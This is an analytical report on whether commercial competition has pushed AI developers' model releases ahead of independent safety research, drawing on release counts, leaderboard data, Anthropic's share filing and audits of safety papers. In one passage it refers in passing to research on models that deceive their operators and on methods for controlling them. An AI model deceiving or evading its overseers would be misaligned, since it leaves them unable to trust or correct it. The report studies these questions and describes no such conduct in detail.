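# Whether market incentives push commercial chatbots and language models ahead of academic safety research

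## What the claim says and what would test it

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write, answer questions and produce code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are products that companies build around these models. At least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts. Companies build nearly all of these systems, while universities, public institutes and non-profits study the harm they may do.

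A common claim is that AI companies have moved ahead of safety researchers because they compete for customers and investors. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, heard a version of it from industry insiders, who doubted that anyone could reconcile the race between "labs, companies and countries" with the push for safety. Their version complicates the claim because rivalry between countries is not market competition. In the academic version, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that as companies race to commercialise their models, business incentives increasingly shape what their researchers study.

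The claim combines a descriptive part, that developers are ahead of independent safety research, with a causal part, that market incentives put them there. Developers could be ahead for ordinary reasons unrelated to profit. Companies could also be hurrying for money while outside researchers kept pace, in which case there would be no gap.

In this report, safety research means work that finds, measures or reduces harm from AI systems. Strauss and colleagues count work on every stage of a product's life, including its use after release, while an earlier count by Delaney and colleagues included only technical work before deployment. Independent research is research done by universities, public institutes or non-profits without direction from the model's developer. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability publicly known at a given date. Release means making a model available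 to customers or the public, so a model that only the company's own staff can use is unreleased.

People often confuse this claim with a related one, that a company's models may advance faster than its own safety work. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, registered in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. In its filing, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, it warned that using AI in its own research may cause capabilities "to advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety work. That gap could be wide even if university researchers knew everything the company knew.

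### Three senses of "ahead"

A company is ahead in time when people use its product before independent researchers have studied it. Companion chatbots, which people use for company or romance, are a fair example. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of users has risen rapidly, but that little research has followed people through sustained or socially complex use. Strauss and colleagues searched thousands of papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large companies and six American universities, and found none on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they would have missed papers that used other wording, as well as any from other institutions. Even so, finding none suggests that these companies and universities published little on either topic.

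Being ahead in volume means having more models and money than there is research. Anthropic alone spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. No university safety group has a budget close to that. But spending can't be compared directly with papers, and the companies published fewer papers. Strauss and colleagues credited each institution with a share of every paper equal to its share of the authors. By that count, the six universities produced 3,578 generative-AI papers and the five companies 1,527. The companies' papers still had more influence, with 119,845 citations against the universities' 78,858. Anyone who says that developers are "ahead" on research has to specify whether they mean papers or citations.

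In the remaining sense, the company is ahead because it knows things about its product that outsiders do not. Strauss and colleagues list what only the developer holds, including logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data that shaped the model's behaviour, and internal test results. The developer may also have a better model than the public does. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying reporting by Axios, describes unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than the public ones. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, a forum post of November 2026, uses a chart by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, to estimate that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by about 5 points on a capability index, averaged from late February to late September. The estimate is rough, since it rests on one person's reading of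 one chart, and it covers only one company.

The developer of an unreleased model is ahead of independent researchers in knowledge but not in time, because no customer is using the model yet. If the company holds it back for another three months of testing, the delay adds no unstudied use for those researchers to worry about, but it can widen the gap in knowledge by lengthening the period in which only the company's staff can study the model. Brinton objects to this exclusive access and would let companies use only publicly released models in their own research.

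### How a chatbot reaches its users

The table shows the steps for a typical model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves) stay with the company. In practice the steps overlap and repeat.

| Stage | What the company does | What independent researchers can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Trains the model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months | Usually nothing, and few details about the data |
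| Post-training | Refines the model with worked examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers | Usually nothing |
| Internal tests | Looks for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, often going back to post-training | Usually nothing |
| External tests | May invite outside organisations to test the model | Early access for the invited few |
| System card | Publishes a document on the model's tests, risks and safeguards | The company's own account |
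| Release | Opens the chatbot to the public, or lets other firms' software send requests to the model | **First general access** |
| Later updates | Adjusts the model, its filters and its tools | A product that may differ from the one they began to study |

Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before customers can use it. An outside organisation that runs such tests is called an external evaluator. External evaluators can find things that the company's staff missed, but Bengio and colleagues note that limited access hampers them. Other researchers can start studying the model only when it is released. Some companies publish the weights for download (an open-weight release), which lets researchers examine the model's internals on their own machines. With a closed model, they mostly send it questions and read the answers.

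Strauss and colleagues point out that the model researchers reach through a developer API may lack many of the safeguards in the public chatbot, so findings about one may not hold for the other. They add that academic partnerships with companies typically limit access tightly and require corporate approval before publication.

Researchers cannot study how the public uses a chatbot until the public has it, so some lag between release and research would exist even if charities made all the chatbots. The lag is evidence about market incentives only where a company could have shortened it, by opening the model to outsiders earlier or running a small trial first, and chose not to.

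Risk also begins before release, because companies use new models internally first. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, told Gioino (2026) that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on models in use inside the labs.

### Incentives to hurry

Anthropic's share filing gives unusually concrete evidence of the commercial pressures on one firm. More than 80 percent of the company's sales in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This gives the company an obvious reason to keep releasing new models, and the industry does release them at short intervals. But the figure probably overstates how much revenue a delay would cost. Customers switch to a new model when it is available, but without it many would keep paying for the old one unless a rival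 had something better.

Market share matters here because a monopolist, though it would also want revenue, could spend an extra month on testing and lose little. A developer whose rival is about to launch has more to lose by waiting. Bengio and colleagues write that a developer who delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to a less cautious one. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the lead among paid models for long, Yeni Şafak reports, and open-weight models trail the closed ones by only about four months. In a passage that Yeni Şafak quotes, Anthropic acknowledged to investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals who accept no such limits.

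Investors also add pressure. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that many of those costs are fixed while revenue varies with use, so slower growth than expected could leave the company short of cash. Growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third, and the company's estimated value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion.

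The effect of competition for talent is less clear. Researchers may prefer the lab with the strongest models and the most computing power, which gives firms a reason to stay ahead. But Business Today reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to stop training new models altogether, and a firm could presumably lose such people by going too fast.

Companies that go public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These risk factors describe what might happen, so Anthropic's filing is good evidence that its management sees the trade-off, but not that the company has ever cut a test short because of it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi draws a firmer conclusion from the same filing, that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does and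 expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research.

### Incentives to take care

Markets also sometimes penalize unsafe products, most clearly through liability. Families have sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over products that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and Strauss and colleagues count nearly 30 copyright suits against model developers. It is uncertain whether the law will hold companies liable. Bengio and colleagues observe that harm is often hard to trace to one design choice and that several firms may share responsibility for a single product.

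Liability can also discourage companies from sharing data, because the logs that would let outsiders measure harm would also interest a plaintiff's lawyer. Strauss and colleagues call the companies' secrecy "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure". If they are right, the threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to make its chatbot safer, but also a reason to stop independent researchers from finding out whether it has.

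Reputation works in a similar way. Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the listed risks. A reputation for safety can also help a company commercially in ways that have little to do with safety. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a critic of concentrated corporate power, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the companies' views on safety are genuine, but that commercial considerations matter a great deal while cheaper Chinese models threaten their position. A company's statements about safety are therefore weak evidence of its motives.

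Business customers are another source of demand for safety. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. A bank or insurer that offers a model to its own clients has good reason to want one that does not invent facts. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that competition among firms that build on a model generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. These incentives are limited because customers pay for protection from harm to themselves. When someone uses a model to make a sexual image of another person without consent, the victim is not the customer, and Bengio and colleagues treat such harms as a standard market failure.

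A company can also take on a legal duty that constrains its market incentives. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. But thezvi doubts the strength of this constraint, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust meant to uphold it.

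### Other explanations for a gap

Suppose developers are ahead. Profit is one explanation among several.

Research may simply take longer than engineering. The best systems improve noticeably each month, while a study of how a year of chatbot use affects people takes a year, plus the time to recruit participants and publish the results. Some of the questions are also hard to answer. For example, neither researchers nor a model's developers can often trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

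Outsiders also lack access and computing power. Developing a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so no university can rebuild one to check how it works. This explanation overlaps with the market one because companies choose to withhold logs and may well do so for commercial reasons, although the price of chips would keep academics out under any economic system.

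A third possibility is that much of the safety research has moved from universities into companies. In the sample of Strauss and colleagues, safety and reliability work made up 16 percent of the companies' generative-AI papers and 12 percent of the universities'. Academic experts also often take jobs in corporate labs. The total effort on safety could then be large despite a gap between companies and universities, although outsiders would have to take the companies' word for much of it.

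Governments compete too. Many now treat AI as economically and strategically important, and a state that fears falling behind another may be lenient on safety rules whatever its companies want. Strauss and colleagues think that a philosophy centred on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) has also drawn researchers towards the dangers of the model itself and away from the everyday harms of products.

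Their own figures show how hard it is to separate these causes. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6 percent of papers from universities, which have no chatbot to sell. These counts could mean that the profit motive keeps companies away from such work while a lack of data keeps academics from it, or that something else, such as fashion or difficulty, holds both back.

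### What evidence could show about cause

Counts of models, papers and testing days can establish that a gap exists and how large it is. They are weak evidence of its cause unless they include a comparison, ideally of the same organisation before and after commercial pressure on it increased. Google DeepMind comes close to providing one. Its published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, around the time it was changing from a research lab into the developer of Google's Gemini chatbot, and Strauss and colleagues suspect it published less for competitive reasons. However, publications across their sample seem to have fallen in the same period, so only the extent to which DeepMind's decline was steeper suggests a cause specific to DeepMind.

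Economic models, including "race models" in which rivals can move faster by spending less on safety, show that a mechanism is coherent and under what conditions it would operate, but they cannot show that real companies meet those conditions. Experiments can isolate a cause because the experimenter changes only the competitive pressure, but a player in a laboratory game is in a very different position from a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments.

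Case histories give more direct evidence of how a company made its decision. Few kinds of evidence would show motive more clearly than an internal message in which a manager shortens a test because a rival is about to launch. But these cases are a skewed sample, because journalists and courts investigate the releases that went wrong, while a rushed launch that caused no harm leaves little record.

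Cases in which companies delayed or withheld releases count against the strong version of the claim, that competition makes restraint impossible. Anthropic, for instance, put off the pre-training of a recent model to strengthen its security. How much each case counts depends on what the company stood to lose by waiting. A company gives up very little if its rivals are waiting too or if it has a comfortable lead. The strongest evidence comes from companies that could expect to lose customers and waited anyway.

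## How many models are released, how fast and by whom

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable AI models that appeared in 2025. Companies built 87 of them, universities working alone built one, companies and universities together built five, and other organisations built the remaining two. The figures come from a database that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles by hand. Epoch picks models for reasons such as an advance on the state of the art, historical significance or a high number of citations, so the list leaves out most of the models that developers release in a year.

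### Who builds them

Industry's share of notable models has grown steadily over the past decade. Universities' earlier output still shows in the totals since 2014, where they make up nine of the top twenty organisations. Stanford and Tsinghua have 26 models each and Carnegie Mellon has 25, about twice Anthropic's 13. In 2025 neither Stanford nor Carnegie Mellon had more than one.

Tsinghua did better, helping to build four notable models that year. Epoch's table lists it as co-developer of one of them, GLM-4.6, with Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu. Including joint projects raises the universities' share of the 2025 list from 1 percent to a little over 6 percent. That share is still small, and a university that helps build a commercial model is hardly independent of the company developing it.

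A university can study the safety of a chatbot that it could never afford to train. But what it can examine is limited, since developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 models. The shares of models released by companies and universities are weak evidence of motive, because computing costs alone could have pushed universities out.

Within industry, OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) account for 42 of the 95 models. By country, the United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The United States has historically led the count, with China second. The Index assigns a model to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so a cross-border project can count twice.

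### Fewer notable models, faster progress

The number of notable models released each year rose from 33 in 2014 to 119 in 2023, then fell to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. The 2025 fall occurred in every major region. At face value, these figures contradict the claim that developers release more important models every year, as one might expect if companies were racing ever faster.

The drop of three between 2024 and 2025 may disappear as Epoch keeps adding older models to the database. Stanford HAI took its snapshot on 12 February 2026, when a model from December 2025 had barely had time to collect citations. The larger fall after 2023 is harder to explain this way. Some of it could reflect the make-up of the list, which also covers AI systems other than language models and includes some that their developers never released.

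Companies produced fewer notable models, but the best of them improved faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years it examined as in the two years before, with the change of pace in April 2024. Outside researchers therefore have fewer systems to examine, but findings about each of them go out of date sooner.

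Epoch observes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. This technical explanation doesn't require any increase in competition, though competition might still explain why so many laboratories adopted these methods so quickly.

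### Seven weeks at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus. The median stay at the top in that period was about seven weeks.

The table uses August 2025 to April 2026 to illustrate the intervals. The dates and scores come from Epoch, and the last column shows how many days passed before another model scored higher.

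| Model | Company | Release | ECI score | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.48 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.43 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.85 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.91 | 49 |
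| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.29 | Still leading in June 2026 |

A new model took the lead every 43 days on average, but only two of the six changes moved the lead from one company to another. Google overtook OpenAI in November, and OpenAI retook the lead in December. In the other four changes, one OpenAI model overtook another. OpenAI led for all but 23 days of the period, which is hard to reconcile with Yeni Şafak's report that no company has held the lead for long.

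But OpenAI's rivals were close behind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.3 points lower. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, also came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro. Such narrow leads give a company reason to hurry its next release.

Some of the changes in leader are also too small to mean much, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by half a point, although GPT-5's confidence interval ran from 147 to 156. Epoch says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The ranking is also retrospective, so customers did not have these scores at the time. It leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results.

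Turnover has sped up, but unevenly. After GPT-4, the three longest leads ran back to back from June 2024 to March 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 84 days, o1-mini with 96 and o1 with 98. No completed lead since then has lasted longer than 61 days. But Claude 3 Opus also lost its place in under two months in the spring of 2024, before those longer leads. According to The Decoder, the jumps in capability between leaders have become smaller as well as more frequent.

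Which models appear to lead depends on the index. Every leader of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 was American, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are seven months behind on average. But Lynch (2026) writes in *Inside the AI Index* that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of the performance rankings several times since early 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

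Seven weeks is also much shorter than the time a model stays available. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists November 2027, a year after release, as the earliest that Anthropic will retire Claude Fable 5.2. A six-month study would describe a model that is no longer the strongest but that many people may still be using.

### September 2026 and after

News organisations have counted releases over shorter periods. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei found that ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that figure alongside at least 10 to 12 launches and updates from the major American laboratories in the same month. These counts alone do not show that China had pulled ahead.

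The two numbers measure different things. UDN's *不聽美企喊放慢？*, a Taiwanese news report, explains that Nikkei counted only newly developed models. The count included image and speech generators but excluded models that a company made by improving someone else's. NDTV's American figure includes variants and reasoning tiers of a single model. It also covers fewer companies. NDTV names five, which would mean at least two launches per company, compared with 1.6 for the Chinese firms.

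UDN also cites BenchLM, a website that ranks models. BenchLM counted 2 large language models from eight major Chinese firms in the first quarter of 2026, 17 in the second and 20 in the third, compared with 59 from American firms over the nine months. The first-quarter Chinese figure is doubtful, and so is the sharp rise that follows it, because Epoch's table lists at least six Chinese language models for that quarter from Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba alone. Unless BenchLM left one of those firms out of its eight, it probably used a stricter definition or missed some releases.

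Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together launched 12 models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, bringing their total for the year to 44, according to a later count in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. Those 12 launches average about two a week, compared with fewer than one a week from January to early October, though six weeks is a short period and launches tend to cluster. Google launched four of the 12, all from its Gemini 4 family.

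Most of the other clustered releases came in mid-November. TecAdmin, a how-to site that takes its dates from the companies' own pages, lists eight models released between 9 and 18 November, seven from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and one from Alibaba. *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly review by China's state news agency, Xinhua, adds Z.ai and Baidu to the companies that released new models that month.

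### Why the counts disagree

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 and two cheaper versions, mini and nano, on 17 March. These could fairly count as one release, two or four. The versions differ greatly in ability. GPT-5.4 mini scored 148.96 on the ECI, lower than GPT-5, released seven months earlier, while GPT-5.4 Pro took the lead.

Amar Ujala counts 14 OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 mini but neither GPT-5.4 Pro nor GPT-5.5 Pro, the two most recent leaders in Epoch's data. A reader who used this list to work out how often the frontier advanced would get the wrong answer, although it may be a good guide to what OpenAI sells.

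Releasing the same model with different safeguards also makes counting difficult. TecAdmin lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 separately, but they are the same underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations that it has vetted. A count of new base models (models trained from scratch) would treat the two as one, though someone studying misuse would want to test both.

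Open-weight models increase the numbers further, because anyone can train one a little more on their own data (fine-tuning) and upload the result. Stanford HAI reports that uploads to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have tripled since 2023. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* includes only the open-weight models that its editors think matter, and it still lists 817 from 270 organisations. Few of these can be near the frontier, since Epoch AI finds that even the best open-weight models lag the closed ones.

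Counts of Chinese models vary widely. Stanford HAI lists 30 notable ones for 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis found 857 models from nine Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *研究公司称中国AI开发商只为一小部分模型公布安全测试结果*. Infostart's *Kína lehagyta az egész világot MI-fejlesztésekben* (2025) relays Xinhua's count of 1,509 Chinese models, out of 3,755 worldwide, by the summer of 2025. Qian's *China’s AI Landscape* examined more than 6,000 filings in the government's registry, some of them for products that run another company's model unchanged. The Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’* (2026) picked out five Chinese models over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, one of them a video generator.

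The registry undercounts models, even though Chinese law requires developers to file a model before offering it to the public. Qian found that it records families of models rather than individual ones. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and most later versions do not appear in it.

Updates complicate every count of released models. Epoch has separate entries for the April, June and September 2025 versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it can catch an update when the developer labels it. If a company changes its chatbot's instructions or filters without announcing a new version, the change may go uncounted, even though users could notice it more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Developers can also release a model under a false name. In September 2026, a model called Space Bunny Alpha became popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.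 UDN reports that observers thought it was an unannounced model from the Chinese firm MiniMax.

The best measure to compare with safety research would count only changes in behaviour large enough to make earlier findings unreliable, but none of these sources provides one. Counting every cheap variant probably exaggerates the number of new things to study, and totals that miss unannounced updates leave out some of the changes that matter most to users.

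### Timing and motive

The number of releases doesn't show how carefully each model was tested. SemiAnalysis came closer to judging safety by looking for published test results. It found them for only 3.6 percent of its 857 models, but the companies may have tested others privately.

It is equally hard to tell from a count why models were released, though the products offer some clues. Many of the Chinese models released in September 2026 were small and cheap. UDN attributes this to demand from people running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and process a lot of text. The Los Angeles Times cites a test in which a complex task cost $0.03 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $3.15 with Claude Fable 5. Xinhua saw the same emphasis on low cost in November, when Alibaba's Qwen4-Max cut the average cost of a task by about 60 percent from its predecessor and OpenAI lowered its prices for GPT-6.2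 Astra by 20 percent.

Competition for customers very likely drives releases of this kind, but it may not always reward haste. Lionel Sim, founder of the research company The AI Capitol, argues that customers increasingly respond only to real advances or large price cuts (Báo Mới, *Cuộc đua AI Trung Quốc tăng tốc*, drawing on the South China Morning Post). If he is right, a company gains little by rushing out a minor upgrade.

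The same article reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna about an hour later. OpenAI may well have timed its launch to answer Anthropic's, but it could not have trained and tested the models in that hour. It could have cut its tests short weeks earlier because it expected a rival's launch. It could also have had both models ready and held them back for the right moment, in which case rivalry would have delayed them. Ten days before the releases, Anthropic's chief executive had urged the industry to slow down. The release date alone doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 was tested more or less than it would have been without his concerns.

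## How much independent safety research there is and how late it arrives

Safety research is growing much faster than AI research as a whole. In 2019, the leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 9 papers on safety, or 0.3 percent of their total. In 2026, ICLR and ICML accepted 999, or 8.3 percent, and NeurIPS has not been counted yet. These figures come from using a language model to read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers.

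An older estimate suggests a smaller field. The Emerging Technology Observatory maps research worldwide using a database of hundreds of millions of articles. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2 percent of all AI research. The definition of safety research was very broad, and the machine-learning model that applied it produced some false positives.

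*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) used a keyword search at many of the same conferences and found a higher share that grew more slowly, from about 9 percent in 2022 to about 12 percent in 2025.

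| Count | Papers searched | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | All AI research with English titles and abstracts | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | About 2% (2018–2023) |
| Three-conference count | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | Misalignment and the risks of frontier models, without fairness, truthfulness or general reliability | 0.3% (2019) to 8.3% (2026, without NeurIPS) |
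| Silva and Oduro | Those three and seven others | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, as a main aim of the paper | 0.5% (2020) to 6.4% (2025) |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Those three and the main language-technology conferences | Keywords that include hate speech, illegal content, misuse and factual errors | About 9% (2022) to about 12% (2025) |

### Why the counts differ

Timing explains much of the gap between the 2 percent and 8 percent figures. ETO's data stop at the end of 2023. In that year the three-conference count and Silva and Oduro's count were both 1.5 percent, so "about 2 percent" was a fair description when ETO published it. Both counts were about 4 percent or higher in 2024 and above 6 percent in 2025, so the ETO figure predates most of the field's growth and does not describe its current state.

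The denominators also differ. ETO searched all AI research, which presumably includes much applied work that researchers wouldn't submit to ICLR. Safety work may therefore still make up well below 6 percent of that research, even after the growth of the past three years.

The remaining differences are mostly a matter of definition. Silva and Oduro put discrimination, privacy and similar harms in a separate class, AI ethics, which made up another 6.0 percent of papers in 2025. Adding the two classes gives 12.4 percent, almost the same share that Chalkidis and Søgaard found with broader keywords. The match is partly luck, since Chalkidis and Søgaard also counted work on factual errors and used a different list of conferences, but it suggests that the two teams disagree more about how to classify the research than about what researchers are doing.

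The two narrow counts are not fully independent, because both used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to classify papers from their titles and abstracts alone, and both covered the same three conferences. Silva and Oduro checked their results with a model from another family. The two models' results matched on 98 percent of decisions about which papers to keep as safety or ethics research, but matched less often on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of the paper. The upward trend is therefore more dependable than the figure for any one year.

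### What the papers are about

Silva and Oduro counted 1,282 safety papers for 2025, more than 13 for every notable model that Stanford HAI listed that year. Safety papers are therefore not scarce overall, although many are about the same few models and some have corporate authors.

Safety research is scarce on particular topics. Three kinds of work made up 72 percent of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted: interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its answers), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend). Only 28 of the 2,182 papers dealt mainly with dangerous abilities, biological risk, deception by models or methods for controlling a model that might deceive its operators. People often give these catastrophic risks as the reason for having the field.

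Research on users was just as scarce. About 1 percent of the safety papers studied people, and 0.8 percent drew on evidence from systems in use. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that 10 of some 18,000 papers from 2025 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. Two of the 10 covered addiction, and none covered deskilling, the loss of skills through relying on AI.

These last figures probably understate the research that exists. Psychologists who study people's attachment to chatbots are more likely to publish in psychology journals than at ICML, and Chalkidis and Søgaard cite several studies of both harms from elsewhere. But the counts do show that the computer scientists behind most of the growth have seldom studied these questions.

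### Who writes them

Most safety papers come from outside the leading AI companies. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers in the three-conference count, Google DeepMind had an author on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together these make up about a tenth of the total, or less if some papers had authors from more than one of the three companies. However, the search missed some affiliations, and other companies also publish safety papers.

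Strauss and colleagues compared generative-AI papers from six universities and five companies. Of the 9,439 papers in their sample, 1,178 were on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. The companies devoted a somewhat larger share of their papers to safety, but the universities published so many more papers that they still produced about twice as many on safety.

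Other researchers cited the companies' work far more than the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety research than any of the universities. After adjusting for topic, a company's paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1 percent. The true gap is probably wider, because the data omit about 13,000 citations of a well-known OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. However, citations measure influence, and a paper from the maker of ChatGPT may be cited because of who wrote it or because nobody else could have run the experiment.

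The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Neither group paid much attention to high-stakes uses and harms. These subjects made up 4 percent of all generative-AI papers from the companies and 6 percent of all those from the universities, or 67 and 217 papers when Strauss and colleagues divide each paper among its authors' institutions.

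Within this small group, the universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies published 8. On accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, the universities published 28 and the companies 24. This difference would make sense if companies mainly study the faults that bother their own customers. A chatbot that invents a legal case embarrasses the lawyer who pays for it, while misinformation often harms people who have never used the product. But the numbers are small, and the difference could also arise because accuracy is easier for an engineer to measure.

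The sample has limits. It covers eleven institutions, including six universities, all prominent American ones. It leaves out Oxford, Tsinghua, government institutes and every non-profit. Language models classified the papers as safety or non-safety, and keyword searches identified the high-stakes topics. The data end in March 2025, before much of the growth that Silva and Oduro recorded. The sample is better evidence of how leading companies and universities divided the work than of how much independent research there is today.

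Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, found that universities and other academic institutions also produced the most research in a wider sample of AI preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The sample grew from 12,520 preprints in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. In every major subfield, though, academics and company researchers wrote fewer papers together than they would have if authors had paired up at random. This matters for safety because working with a company is one of the few ways an academic can use its data and computers.

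### How far behind the tested models are

A careful, correct paper can still describe a model that its readers no longer use. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how often this happens in 18,574 papers that tested named language models on practical tasks in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. Nearly all of the papers were published between January 2022 and April 2026.

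Most of these papers test whether a model can do a job, such as diagnosing a patient or answering a legal question. That overlaps with safety research where a wrong answer could hurt somebody, but the audit was not designed to cover red-teaming, alignment or studies of users' wellbeing. It is evidence about the pace of academic testing in general, so we can only guess the pace of safety research from it.

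For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor calculated a gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

gap = score of the best model publicly available on the test date − score of the best model the paper tested

Only 18.4 percent of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could process gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the day the tested model came out if that was later.

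Suppose researchers published a paper on 1 March 2026 about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores about 142. The assumed test date is 2 September 2025, when GPT-5 led with 150, so the gap is 8 points. If the researchers had instead run their tests just before publication, the gap would be nearly 14 points, because GPT-5.3 Codex led by then. A test date earlier than the assumed one would make the gap smaller.

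The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which a gap could be computed. That is about eight months of progress at the rate the top score rose between August 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers published in the first quarter of 2026.

The gap also widened by 4.07 points with each year of publication. Models have improved faster since 2024, so a delay of the same number of months now produces a larger gap in points. The gap could therefore have widened without academics getting slower.

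The 10.45 figure is uncertain because it depends on when researchers ran their tests. It falls to 3.83 if they typically tested a year before publication and rises to 14.84 if they tested on the day of publication. Among the 746 papers that stated a usable test date, the figure was only 3.52, or less than three months of progress.

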